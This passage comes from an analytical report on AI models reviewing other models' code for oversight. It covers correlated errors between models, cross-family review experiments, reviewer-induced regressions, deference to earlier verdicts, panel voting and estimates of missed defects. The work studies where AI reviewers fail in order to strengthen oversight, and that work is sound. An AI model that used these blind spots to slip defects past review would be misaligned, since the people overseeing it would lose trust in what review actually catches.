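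Reliability here is the share of problems solved without failing any test. Suppose single programs solve 80% of problems and voting raises this to 84%, but would have raised it to 90% if failures were independent. The group has gained 4 of the 10 points that independent failures would have allowed, so its effectiveness is 0.4.

| Group | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
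| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from the same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Across all groups of three, effectiveness was 0.43, and voting raised reliability only from 88% to 90%. Each of the 12 models benefited more from being grouped with other models than with copies of itself. The kind of prompt hardly mattered, which is a reason to doubt that teams can get varied opinions by rewording a request to one model. But the prompts in this study only asked for a solution, step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional approach. None of them directed the model's attention to a particular danger, as the instructions that made human reviewers much better at finding security flaws did.

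A weak partner hurt results here too. When Nogueira and colleagues combined programs from different models, no mixed group beat the best single model. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, solved 97% of problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%.

The low figures for mixed groups don't prove that different models share the same peculiar weaknesses. Apart from a separate analysis of boundary cases, the researchers' calculation of independence assumes that all tests are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed that some failures would overlap just because some tests are harder for everyone. The difference between 0.27 and 0.44 is better evidence about the models themselves, since failures overlapped more among programs from the same model even though the tests varied just as much in difficulty.

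Counting shared test failures can also miss a shared misunderstanding. On one problem, which depended on how values were arranged on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. The researchers read the programs and found that most made the same mistake by relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of the arrangement. A reviewer with that misunderstanding could approve all of those programs, even though their test results varied.

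### When models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of models, examined how more than 350 of them answered questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options and the models picked among them at random, they would agree a third of the time.

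This figure is more relevant to the relationship between the writer and the reviewer, because a reviewer that would have made the writer's mistake will probably see nothing wrong with the result. It doesn't measure how often two models are wrong together, so it can't be used in the formulas for missed defects.

Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they shared a developer or architecture, or were similar in size. Kim and colleagues found 97% agreement between two Llama models, one of which added vision to a related text-only model. But models from different developers can also give the same wrong answers. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

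More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers. One possible reason is that strong models fail mainly on questions that are misleading or have a wrong official answer, so they all choose the same option. In the programming results from Nogueira and colleagues, however, stronger models had less in common with other models. Weaker models often shared simple errors, such as using a method too slow for large inputs, which the strongest models avoided. So it is unclear whether better models will be more or less independent as reviewers.

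Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two good models agree most of the time just by being right. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, that corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

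The expected agreement depends on each model's accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65%. If they agree on 80%, the measure is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also detects when two models split their probability between the same answers.

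Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Their similarity measure, CAPA, accounts for accuracy but not for the difficulty of each question, so part of the similarity it measures could come from questions that are hard for all models.

Even unrelated models can look alike when the same questions are hard for all of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would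 depend only on the outcomes. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether the models reason alike.

### From writing errors to missed defects

These experiments measure how models write programs or answer questions, and spotting a mistake is a different task from avoiding one. The models that Blain and Noiseux tested flagged most of their own vulnerable programs when asked to look for flaws. So two models that write the same bug may not both miss it in review, and the overlap in what AI reviewers miss could be smaller than these studies suggest. It could also be larger, because a reviewer sees the writer's solution and may follow its reasoning, whereas the agents in the interceptor experiment each started from scratch.

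The studies also provide little evidence about sibling models, which are different models from one family. Nogueira and colleagues compared repeated solutions from one model with solutions from different models, but the different models included two generations of Claude Haiku and several models in the Qwen 2.5 series. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, programs from the same agent tool could come from siblings or from one model writing in two languages. Kim and colleagues do report a separate effect of sharing a developer, but for answers to questions. Sibling reviewers probably fall between copies of one model and models from different developers. Where they fall will depend on how much training they share, which outsiders often don't know.

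One useful measurement of overlap in actual code review comes from the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, though it compares a model with people. About 18% of the bugs got past both the human reviewers and Claude Opus 5, compared with the 14% expected if their misses had been unrelated. So people and a model found some of the same bugs hard despite their very different training. The excess over 14% was small enough that adding the model was worthwhile, since adding a second group of similar people would have left at least 25% of the bugs undetected.

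## Experiments in which one model reviews another's work

The most direct way to test whether a reviewer from another model family helps is to have models review each other's work. The results can be hard to interpret, because switching from self-review to review by another developer's model changes the reviewer's training and may also change how good the reviewer is in general.

### Claude and GPT-5.5 as each other's reviewers

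*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 medium and hard tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems with hidden tests. The problems appeared after both models' training data ended, so neither model could have memorized a solution. One model wrote a Python program. The reviewer then received the problem and the program, looked for bugs without running anything, and returned either the original program or a corrected version.

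| Writer | Reviewer | Tasks passed | Fixed by review | Broken by review | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 106 (91.4%) | – | – | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 | $0.38 | 118 s |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 83 (71.6%) | – | – | $0.19 | 39 s |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 | $0.31 | 68 s |
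| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 | $0.44 | 112 s |

Both reviewers significantly improved GPT-5.5's programs. Claude's review cost about $1.40 per additional task passed, and GPT-5.5's cost about $0.95. Claude's review did not improve its own programs, and GPT-5.5's review made them significantly worse. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's 106 working programs. These failures are reviewer-induced regressions, in which a reviewer's change makes correct code wrong.

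Xiang and colleagues read some of these cases. In one, Claude had written a working program to find the median of a moving window of numbers. GPT-5.5 replaced its sorted list with a different data structure, and the new version failed. In another, GPT-5.5 reviewed its own program and deleted a check that protected an edge case. The helpful reviews they read tended to fix one detail and keep the rest, but the researchers did not count how often each model rewrote a program. Their prompt may have encouraged rewriting, because the reviewer always had to return a full program and was never asked to decide first whether anything was wrong. Models that overcorrect would do especially badly with this prompt.

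The prompt also mixes review with a second attempt at the problem, because Claude could ignore GPT-5.5's program and solve the task itself. Claude solves 91.4% of these tasks alone, slightly more than the 89.7% it reached as a reviewer, so the experiment doesn't show that the drafts helped. A team with access to both models could have had Claude write the program at about half the cost.

GPT-5.5's self-review is harder to explain as a fresh attempt. If GPT-5.5 had started over, it would have been expected to pass about 72% of the tasks again, but with self-review it passed 84.5%. It apparently made some use of the draft or worked more carefully as a reviewer. Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to programming. In one of Claude's 26 fixes, the reviewer only removed formatting marks that had kept the test system from reading the program, and the researchers don't report how many other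 fixes were like this.

The two cross-family arrangements did not differ significantly. Claude reviewing GPT-5.5 passed 13 tasks that the reverse arrangement failed, and failed 5 that the reverse arrangement passed (p = 0.14 after correction for multiple comparisons). The experiment therefore shows that Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's drafts and that GPT-5.5's review damaged Claude's, but not which arrangement gives the better final program.

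The relevant evidence on whether GPT-5.5 needs a reviewer from another family is that 104 tasks passed after Claude's review and 98 after GPT-5.5's own. With a difference of six, the test that Xiang and colleagues used gives a significant result only if self-review succeeded on no task where Claude's review failed. One such task would raise the p-value to 0.07, before any correction. The experiment is too small to settle the question, and it covers only one pair of models on short, self-contained programs.

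### One outside review or two reviews by the same model

Song's experiment avoids the problem of rewriting, because reviewers only listed the errors they found. It used 30 pieces of work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean: ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors (150 in total), such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function. Claude reviewed the pieces in four arrangements. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed them in two, with and without the request that Claude had originally received. Each of the ten arrangements was run three times on every piece, for a total of 900 sessions.

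No outside reviewer had a significantly higher F1 than Claude in a fresh session. GPT-5.4 scored about 32%, Claude 28.6%, Gemini Pro 27% to 29% and Gemini Flash 24% to 27%. Claude scored highest on the Python code, with 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4. Every outside reviewer scored higher than Claude on the tutorials. Song did not test whether these differences between kinds of work were significant.

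One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), significantly more than the 64 (42.7%) found by two fresh Claude reviews. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 45% and 57% of the errors, and Claude pairs found between 30% and 43%.

The first Claude review found 56 errors. A second Claude review found 8 that the first had missed, while GPT-5.4 found 29. GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer, finding 64 errors in total compared with at most 37 for the second Claude review. But most of its advantage was on errors that the first review had missed. Of the 56 errors that the first review had found, GPT-5.4 found 35 and the second Claude review found up to 29.

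Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the mixed pair's result is weaker evidence than it looks that a different model adds coverage. On the 29 pieces of work where every session succeeded, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. That difference of four percentage points could easily be due to chance. A team could therefore get much of the improvement by using GPT-5.4 twice. Adding Gemini Pro as a third reviewer helped very little, raising the mixed pair's total from 56.7% to 58.0%.

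Song also measured how much two reviews overlap:

overlap = errors that both reviews found / errors that at least one review found

Two fresh Claude reviews overlapped by 52.2% on average. A Claude review overlapped with a GPT-5.4 review by 46% and with a Gemini Flash review by 37%. We would expect differences in ability to cause some of this drop. If one reviewer finds 20 errors and another finds 60, their overlap can't exceed a third, even if the weaker reviewer finds nothing new. The Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews in the main comparison still found more of the same errors than chance would predict. If their findings had been unrelated, together they would have found about 96 errors instead of 85.

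The experiment provides little evidence about whether Claude overlooks mistakes it makes naturally because, according to Song's logs, Claude planted the errors deliberately, in separate sessions. A planted error doesn't come from a mistaken belief that the writer and a reviewer of the same family might share. The results are therefore better evidence about whether two reviewers miss the same errors than about whether a reviewer should differ from the writer.

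A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, partly by comparing words with a Korean answer key. It may have undercounted Claude's correct findings, because 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews in the first run were in English. It also counted reports of genuine errors that nobody had planted as false alarms. Outside reviewers raised their own kind of false alarm in 136 cases, when they said that a feature or tool in Claude's work didn't exist, perhaps because their training data didn't cover it.

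Song had written three earlier reports about arrangements within a single model, and the new analysis weakens the first of them:

- The first report concluded that a fresh session improves review, but it tested only one of the three runs. Claude's F1 in a fresh session was 37.2% in that run, then 25.0% and 23.7% in the others. Over all the usable runs, the advantage shrinks to an insignificant 1.5 percentage points.
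- The second report found that another round of review in the same conversation produced 62% more false alarms without finding more errors. The new analysis supports this, as a repeated review is the only arrangement with a significantly lower F1 than a fresh one (21.7%).
- The third report describes a pilot in which a worker, a verifier and a director, all the same model, reviewed in stages. The later stages could see the earlier conclusions and merely confirmed them. This resembles the deference to earlier verdicts that Shahriar and colleagues measured, but a pilot is weak evidence.

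Before the new analysis, Song checked the records of all 900 sessions. In one run of 30 same-conversation reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the data files, so Song could not confirm that the model had produced them. Song excluded that run, along with 14 outside reviews that had crashed or returned unreadable answers. The remaining Claude reviews also lack raw output, and Song calls them unverified. The comparison between Claude and the outside models depends on those reviews, so an independent replication would be useful.

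### Self, sibling and stranger

Neither experiment had a model review the work of a sibling, meaning another model from the same family. Lu and colleagues did, but none of their tasks involved code. For the stronger reasoning models, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, checking a sibling's answers helped somewhat more than checking their own, but less than checking answers from another family.

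The effect of reasoning training supports the same conclusion. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after this training, which raised the average accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35 percentage points. The trained models accepted more wrong answers when they checked their own work. Self-checking became less useful, while checking answers from other model families became more useful. A general improvement in checking ability would not explain both changes.

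Differences in ability could still explain part of the pattern. Lu and colleagues measured the gain in accuracy from checking, and a weak solver has more room to improve. Checking can add at most 10 percentage points for a solver that is right 90% of the time, but up to 60 for one that is right 40% of the time. Most solvers in other families are weaker than the strongest models, so those models' cross-family averages include more solvers with room to improve. Weaker solvers probably also make more obvious mistakes.

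The researchers also counted a model before and after its final training as two separate families, so a raw Llama model checking a finished Llama model counts as cross-family. The cross-family group therefore includes some closely related models, which may hide part of the real difference between same-family and cross-family checking.

Models also gained more from checking mathematics and logic puzzles than from checking factual answers. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but checking a fact requires knowing it. Code review includes both kinds of work. A reviewer can trace the code to see whether a loop stops one step too early, but it has to know how an outside library behaves. These results therefore don't show how large the advantage of a cross-family reviewer would be for code.

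### Panels of several models

Field data look more favourable to mixing model families. Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, analysed 18 sets of reviews from one software team. Each set contained reports by two to four models that worked separately. The models came from five developers, and together they found 154 defects that a person confirmed with help from Claude. In 87 cases (56.5%), only one model found the defect. No model found more than 64% of the confirmed defects in the code it reviewed.

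These figures show that one review is incomplete, but not that the second review has to come from another model family, because the team never ran the same model twice on the same code. The median overlap between different models was about 37%, but two fresh Claude reviews in Song's experiment overlapped by only 52%. Much of the disagreement between models may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

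Stone also calculates that one developer's models find 33.6% of the defects on average and two developers' models find 57.1%. This overstates the benefit of the second developer, because it counts defects as missed even in code that a developer's models never reviewed. For example, Google's Gemini found 15% of the defects in the code it reviewed but is counted as finding only 4% of the total. *AACR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for code review, reports that a significant portion of valid comments came from a single model and only 11 came from three models. This doesn't show how many new comments a repeat run would have produced either.

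GitHub's command-line coding agent can pair models from different families. When a Claude model writes, GPT-5.4 criticizes its plans, code and tests at selected points. GitHub tested this on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, and reports that adding the reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. On problems that involved at least three files and normally took many steps, the score rose by 3.8%. GitHub published no results for Sonnet with a second Sonnet or with Opus as the reviewer, so any competent reviewer might have produced the same gain. In May, GitHub (2026) added the reverse arrangement, in which Claude reviews the work of GPT models.

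Some studies find no benefit from using a panel of reviewers. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested many ways of combining several AI code reviewers, including votes, averages and trained models. The combination selected in advance tied with the strongest single reviewer, at 73.5% accuracy.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, claim that combining two models makes review worse, but their figures can't be right for the method they describe. They say they kept every finding that either model reported, yet recall fell from 29% for Claude Haiku 4.5 alone to 23% when they added Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding findings can't remove a defect that Haiku had already found. Precision rose at the same time, as one would expect if they had accidentally kept only the findings that both models reported.

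Outside code review, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli calculated the correlation between each pair of models' errors, then used the average to estimate how many unrelated judges would provide as much information:

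effective number of judges = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Errors were only slightly more correlated within model families, at about 0.44, than across them, where the average was 0.39. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60. On three sets of sentences, the panel's majority vote at best matched the accuracy of its most accurate member and at worst was 6.5 percentage points lower.

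This finding seriously weakens the case for treating agreement between AI judges as strong evidence. It matters less for code review, where a team can act on one reviewer's well-supported objection without a majority. The family comparison rests on only two same-family pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. Many of the sentences were also ambiguous, so the models may have agreed on a reasonable reading that most people did not share.

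*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss of information, with ten judges providing about as much as 3.5 independent ones. But it found some benefit from using less closely related models. Two Qwen judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

### Difference or capability

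The best argument for using different models as reviewers starts with the errors that one reviewer misses. In Song's experiment, a second Claude review found 8 more errors and a GPT-5.4 review found 29 more, although the two reviews differed much less on the errors that Claude had already found. In the study by Lu and colleagues, training made models better at checking other models' work and worse at checking their own. The programs that Nogueira and colleagues studied also shared fewer failures when they came from different models. In the reviews that Stone analysed, every developer's models found defects that no other developer's models did. If models differed only in overall ability and the same defects were hard for all of them, a weaker reviewer should rarely catch what a stronger one misses.

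There is also strong evidence that the reviewer's capability matters. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, the final pass rate depended mostly on which model reviewed. It was about 90% when Claude reviewed last and about 84% when GPT-5.5 did, whichever model had written the draft. Review by the weaker outside model made the results worse. In Song's experiment, the least capable outside model was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work, and two reviews by the strongest model were nearly as effective as reviews by the mixed pair. Xiang and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on code repair, where the largest gains came when a stronger model repaired a weaker model's programs.

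To separate the two explanations, researchers can have two models each write code and have both review all of it. Each reviewer's ability, and the difficulty of each writer's defects, then count equally on both sides of this comparison:

benefit of an outside reviewer = average recall of the two cross-family reviews − average recall of the two self-reviews

Suppose model A catches 60% of the defects in its own code and 75% of those in model B's, while model B catches 60% of its own and 45% of A's. If a team that uses B as its writer replaces B's self-review with a review by A, recall rises by 15 percentage points. Model A's better reviewing and the fact that model B's defects are easier to catch together explain the whole improvement, though the team may attribute it to the difference between the families. Cross-family reviews average (75 + 45) / 2 = 60%, the same as self-reviews.

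The four reviewed arrangements in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues fit this design, except that the experiment measured final programs instead of recall. Self-review ended with 204 of 232 programs passing and cross-family review with 200, so on average an outside reviewer brought no benefit. But cross-family reviewers fixed more of the 43 faulty drafts than self-reviewers did (29 versus 24) and broke more of the 189 working ones (18 versus 9). Perhaps outside reviewers notice more real defects and also misunderstand more unfamiliar code, or perhaps they just rewrite more. An experiment in which reviewers report defects without changing the program could distinguish these explanations.

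A similar comparison tests whether the two reviewers should be different models. It compares the mixed pair's recall with the average recall of two pairs that each use one model twice. In Song's experiment, the Claude pair found 42.7% of the errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 52.4%, an average of about 48%. The mixed pair found about 57%, so mixing the models seems to have added roughly nine percentage points that their average ability doesn't explain. But a team choosing reviewers would compare the mixed pair with the better of the other two, and that gain was only four points and not significant.

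The evidence so far suggests that capability matters more than difference between models when a team chooses a single reviewer, but less when it adds a second. This conclusion is tentative because it relies heavily on two fairly small experiments, one with contest problems and the other with planted errors that were mostly not in code.

A better experiment would use at least two model families, with a stronger and a weaker model from each, and have every model review every program in a fresh session. This would separate self-review from review by another model in the same family, which none of the code experiments has done. The defects should be ones the models made, confirmed by tests the reviewers can't see, because a writer and other models in its family can share a misunderstanding only if the writer had one. The reviewers should also see correct programs, so that researchers can count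 false alarms. Every reviewer should have the same instructions, tools and number of attempts.

Such an experiment needs many different programs, not just repeated reviews of a few. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, tested review arrangements on eight pieces of code with one planted defect each, three times per arrangement. In one comparison, two rounds of review found the defect in 22 of 24 attempts, and a single round found it in 14 of 24. A test that treats the 24 attempts as independent gives p = 0.017, but most defects were found either every time or never, so the attempts were not independent. When Kwon treated the eight pieces of code as the units, the p-value rose to 0.0625. Chance variation was also large, since two arrangements with identical first-round prompts found the defect 15 and 20 times in that round.

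## How to arrange review between models for oversight

A review arrangement works as oversight if it can stop a bad change no matter who wrote it, and if the people responsible know roughly how many bad changes it misses. The evidence supports some parts of this arrangement much better than others.

### Choosing the reviewers

The first reviewer should be the most capable model the team can afford, even if it comes from the same model family as the writer. The evidence for this is fairly good. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, the final pass rate depended mostly on which model reviewed, and a weaker reviewer from another family did harm. To check whether a candidate is capable enough, a team can test whether it can tell several dozen of the project's past bugs from their repaired versions.

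A second reviewer adds most when it misses different defects from the first, which is a reason to use a model from another developer, though the evidence for this is weaker. Song found that GPT-5.4 added far more to a Claude review than a second Claude review did, but two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. The other developer's model may also raise more false alarms. On the Python code in that experiment, precision averaged 47% for Claude in a fresh session and 36% for GPT-5.4.

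*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used one underlying model both to generate code and to review it. Writers changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and after 53% of its comments on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on the model's own code.

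They also tested the reviewer on known bugs from OpenAI's code while varying how much reasoning it could do, and those results are less reassuring. The reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as they cut the reasoning. This could be because the reviewer shares blind spots with Codex, or because Codex had already removed its obvious bugs. Testing an equally capable model from another developer on the same bugs would help separate the two explanations. The test probably understates any shared blind spots, because it contains only bugs that an earlier OpenAI reviewer had found and people had confirmed.

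### What the reviewers should see

Each review should start in a fresh session, which prevents the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured. Song found almost no overall gain from fresh sessions, but they require very few extra resources.

Reviewers also need access to the code base. Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the repository and run code than when it saw only the diff. The comparison doesn't show whether searching or running code helped more. Access can also expose older bugs. Anthropic reports that its reviewer, while checking a change to the encryption code in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, found one in adjacent code that silently wiped the stored encryption keys at every sync. Kumar's experiment suggests that it is better to let the reviewer look things up than to select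 the context for it.

The evidence conflicts on whether reviewers should see the requirements. Song gave each outside model the same work with and without the original request. Without it, F1 rose from 24.0% to 27.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 26.8% to 29.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but hardly changed for GPT-5.4. Song suggests that a reviewer without the requirements has to judge the work on its merits instead of comparing it with a list of requirements. But these differences are small, Song did not test them for significance, and Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing.

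Many of Song's planted errors, such as contradictions, were also visible in the work itself. But when a program runs correctly and doesn't do what was requested, a reviewer who doesn't know the request will see nothing wrong. At least one reviewer should therefore get the requirements, in the words of whoever asked for the change. If the writer summarizes them, any misreading is passed on to the reviewer. A team that runs two reviews can withhold the requirements from one reviewer and see whether that helps.

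The reviewer's prompt should leave out the writer's identity, the writer's assurances and any earlier verdicts. In experiments by Shahriar and colleagues, labels and prior verdicts changed how willing many models were to object, though those models could hardly tell safe code from vulnerable code. A simple program can assemble the review material so that the writer doesn't control it. The code itself can also contain assurances, such as a comment that another function has already checked the input. Deleting all comments would remove useful information, so the instructions should tell the reviewer to verify such comments.

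For the same reason, reviewers should record their verdicts before they see anyone else's.

### Dividing the work

A general review is likely to miss some types of defect more than others. In Chromium OS, human reviewers rarely caught faulty access control, missing input validation or use of a resource after its release. A team can assign each of these types to a separate reviewer that checks for nothing else.

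Studies of human reviewers give strong evidence for telling them what to look for. Developers whom Braz and colleagues told to look for security issues found far more vulnerabilities than those who weren't told. This may be partly because the others didn't feel responsible for security. Three of them said that finding the MD5 flaw was not their job, and one of the three assumed that somebody else would assess security. The evidence for models is thin. Similar instructions made them object more often, but mostly didn't make them better at telling good code from bad. At least one reviewer should keep a general brief, because people who searched for a vulnerability stopped reporting ordinary bugs.

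Anthropic already divides the work like this. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, describes several agents that review each pull request, each with a narrow focus and access to records of past incidents. Clinton says one reason is that such agents don't share biases and blind spots. That can be only partly true if they run on the same model, because a narrow task can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

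Some defects are hard to find by reading, including many that depend on timing, configuration or unusual inputs. Tests are the obvious way to look for these, and the railway-signalling experiment, in which a code reader and a tester made the best pair, gives moderate support for using them. The code's writer should preferably not be the one who writes the tests. At Sony Mobile, components had more defects when only the writers had tested the changes. A reviewer could write tests from the requirements before it opens the diff, so that it doesn't adopt the writer's reasoning, but none of the experiments has tried this.

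Tests can also check rules that must always hold. Anthropic tests rules such as "user A can never read user B's data", and Clinton says this testing triggers additional manual reviews. These tests are useful because they target access control, where human reviewers did badly. Static analysis tools, which look for known patterns of error without running the program, use few enough resources to run on all code. However, they can't be relied on to catch what reviewers miss, since they missed nearly all the vulnerable programs in the study by Blain and Noiseux.

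### Who can stop a change

Suppose three reviewers separately check the same 1,000 changes, 100 of which are defective. Half of the defective changes contain a familiar kind of bug, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and the other half contain an unfamiliar kind, which each catches 30% of the time. Each reviewer therefore catches 60% of the defective changes. Each also objects to 10% of the 900 sound changes, and one reviewer's false alarms are unrelated to another's.

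The table compares several rules for combining the three reviewers' verdicts. Under the last rule, a person decides whenever the reviewers disagree, and a change that all three reject goes back to the writer. The person stops 80% of the defective changes they read and 5% of the sound ones.

| Rule | Defective changes stopped | Sound changes stopped | Changes a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60 | 90 | 0 |
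| Any objection blocks | 83 | 244 | 0 |
| Majority decides | 59 | 25 | 0 |
| A person settles disagreements | 74 | 13 | 288 |

Majority voting stops slightly fewer defective changes than one reviewer, because two reviewers rarely object to the same unfamiliar bug. It greatly reduces false alarms, so it may suit a team that mainly wants to save time, but it is hard to justify for oversight.

Blocking on any objection stops the most defects, but three quarters of the blocked changes are sound. Blocking sound changes wastes time, and a writer that tries to satisfy a mistaken objection may break working code. In the last row, a person releases most of the sound changes but also overrules nine correct objections. A team could reasonably block on any objection in its most critical code and have a person settle disagreements elsewhere.

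All three reviewers approve 17 of the defective changes. If their misses were unrelated, all three would approve only about six. The person never sees these 17, because the reviewers don't disagree about them.

The cost of false alarms depends on who has to check them. Trębacz and colleagues propose that a reviewer should report a problem only if this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

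Solving for the probability gives the confidence at which a report becomes worthwhile:

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a bug report takes 15 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another half hour. A bug that would take ten hours to deal with later is worth reporting if it is at least 7% likely to be real (0.75 / 10.5). If the bug would take only one hour, the threshold is 50%.

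OpenAI gave up some recall because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. An oversight system can allow more false alarms if a model checks each complaint before a person sees it, but that model might dismiss a real defect.

Reviewers can make their findings easier to check by supplying evidence. Anthropic requires its review agents to write a proof that each finding is valid. A sensible rule would let an objection block a change at once if it comes with a test that fails because of the defect, and send other objections to a person. Discarding objections that lack proof would favour defects that are easy to demonstrate over those that depend on rare timing. People shouldn't rely on the reviewer's severity labels to decide what to read first. In Song's experiment, outside reviewers rated 70% of the real errors they found as major or critical, but also 55% of their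 false alarms.

### Measuring what gets through

A team can estimate a reviewer's recall by planting known defects in the normal stream of changes, without telling the reviewers, and removing them before the code goes into use. Each defect needs a correct counterpart so that the team can also count false alarms. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted defects, its recall on such defects is probably between 67% and 89%. Comparing classes of defects requires that many different defects in each class, not repeated runs of the same few.

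The best defects to plant are mistakes that the writing model made in earlier work and that someone found later, since defects inserted on purpose can't reveal a misunderstanding that the writing and reviewing models share. Even these leave out mistakes that nobody has found.

Audits of approved changes can reveal some of these. The team examines a random sample of approved changes much more thoroughly, with more time, new tests and preferably a different model or a person, because repeating the original review would mostly miss the same defects. In the example above, the reviewers unanimously approved 673 changes, of which 17 were defective. An auditor who catches 80% of defects and checks 100 of these changes would find two on average, with more than a one-in-ten chance of finding none. An audit of that size that finds no defects is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers are catching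 them all.

Anthropic has people review a sample of its automated approvals, and it samples riskier code more heavily. This makes sense for finding the most harmful mistakes, but the sample's raw defect rate will probably overstate the rate for the whole code base. The team can correct for this by weighting each result. If it audits half of the risky changes and 5% of the others, each defect found in the risky group counts as two, and each defect found in the other group counts as 20.

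Capture–recapture estimates the number of undetected defects from the overlap between two reviewers. Ecologists use the method to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. With reviewers, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of real defects that each one finds, m is the number that both find, and N is the unknown total. If the second reviewer finds the same share of the first one's defects as of all defects, then m/n₁ ≈ n₂/N, so:

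N ≈ n₁n₂/m

Suppose a program has 100 defects and each of two reviewers finds 60. If their misses are unrelated, both find the same 36 defects on average, and the formula correctly gives 60 × 60 / 36 = 100. But if they tend to miss the same defects, as in the earlier example where two reviewers from one family both missed 25.5% of defects, they have 45.5 finds in common and the formula gives about 79. Together they have found 74.5 different defects, so the estimate implies that about 5 remain, when the actual number is 25.5.

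In Song's data, the formula greatly underestimates how many errors two reviews miss. One Claude review found 56 of the 150 planted errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64, with 35 found by both. From these counts, the formula estimates about 102 errors in total. The two reviews had found 85, so about 17 should have remained, but 65 did. The underestimate is larger for two Claude reviews, which are more similar to each other. Together they found 64 errors, and the formula gives a total of at most 77, which leaves at most 13 when 86 actually remained.

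The formula can also overestimate the number of defects. Two reviewers with opposite strengths might each find 60 of 100 defects but share only 27, and the formula would then give 133. Assigning reviewers to different classes of defect has the same effect. False alarms that only one reviewer raises also increase the estimate unless someone removes them first. For general reviewers with similar training, however, the estimate is best treated as a minimum. A team can test it by planting defects and counting how many both reviewers miss.

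### How AI laboratories review their own code

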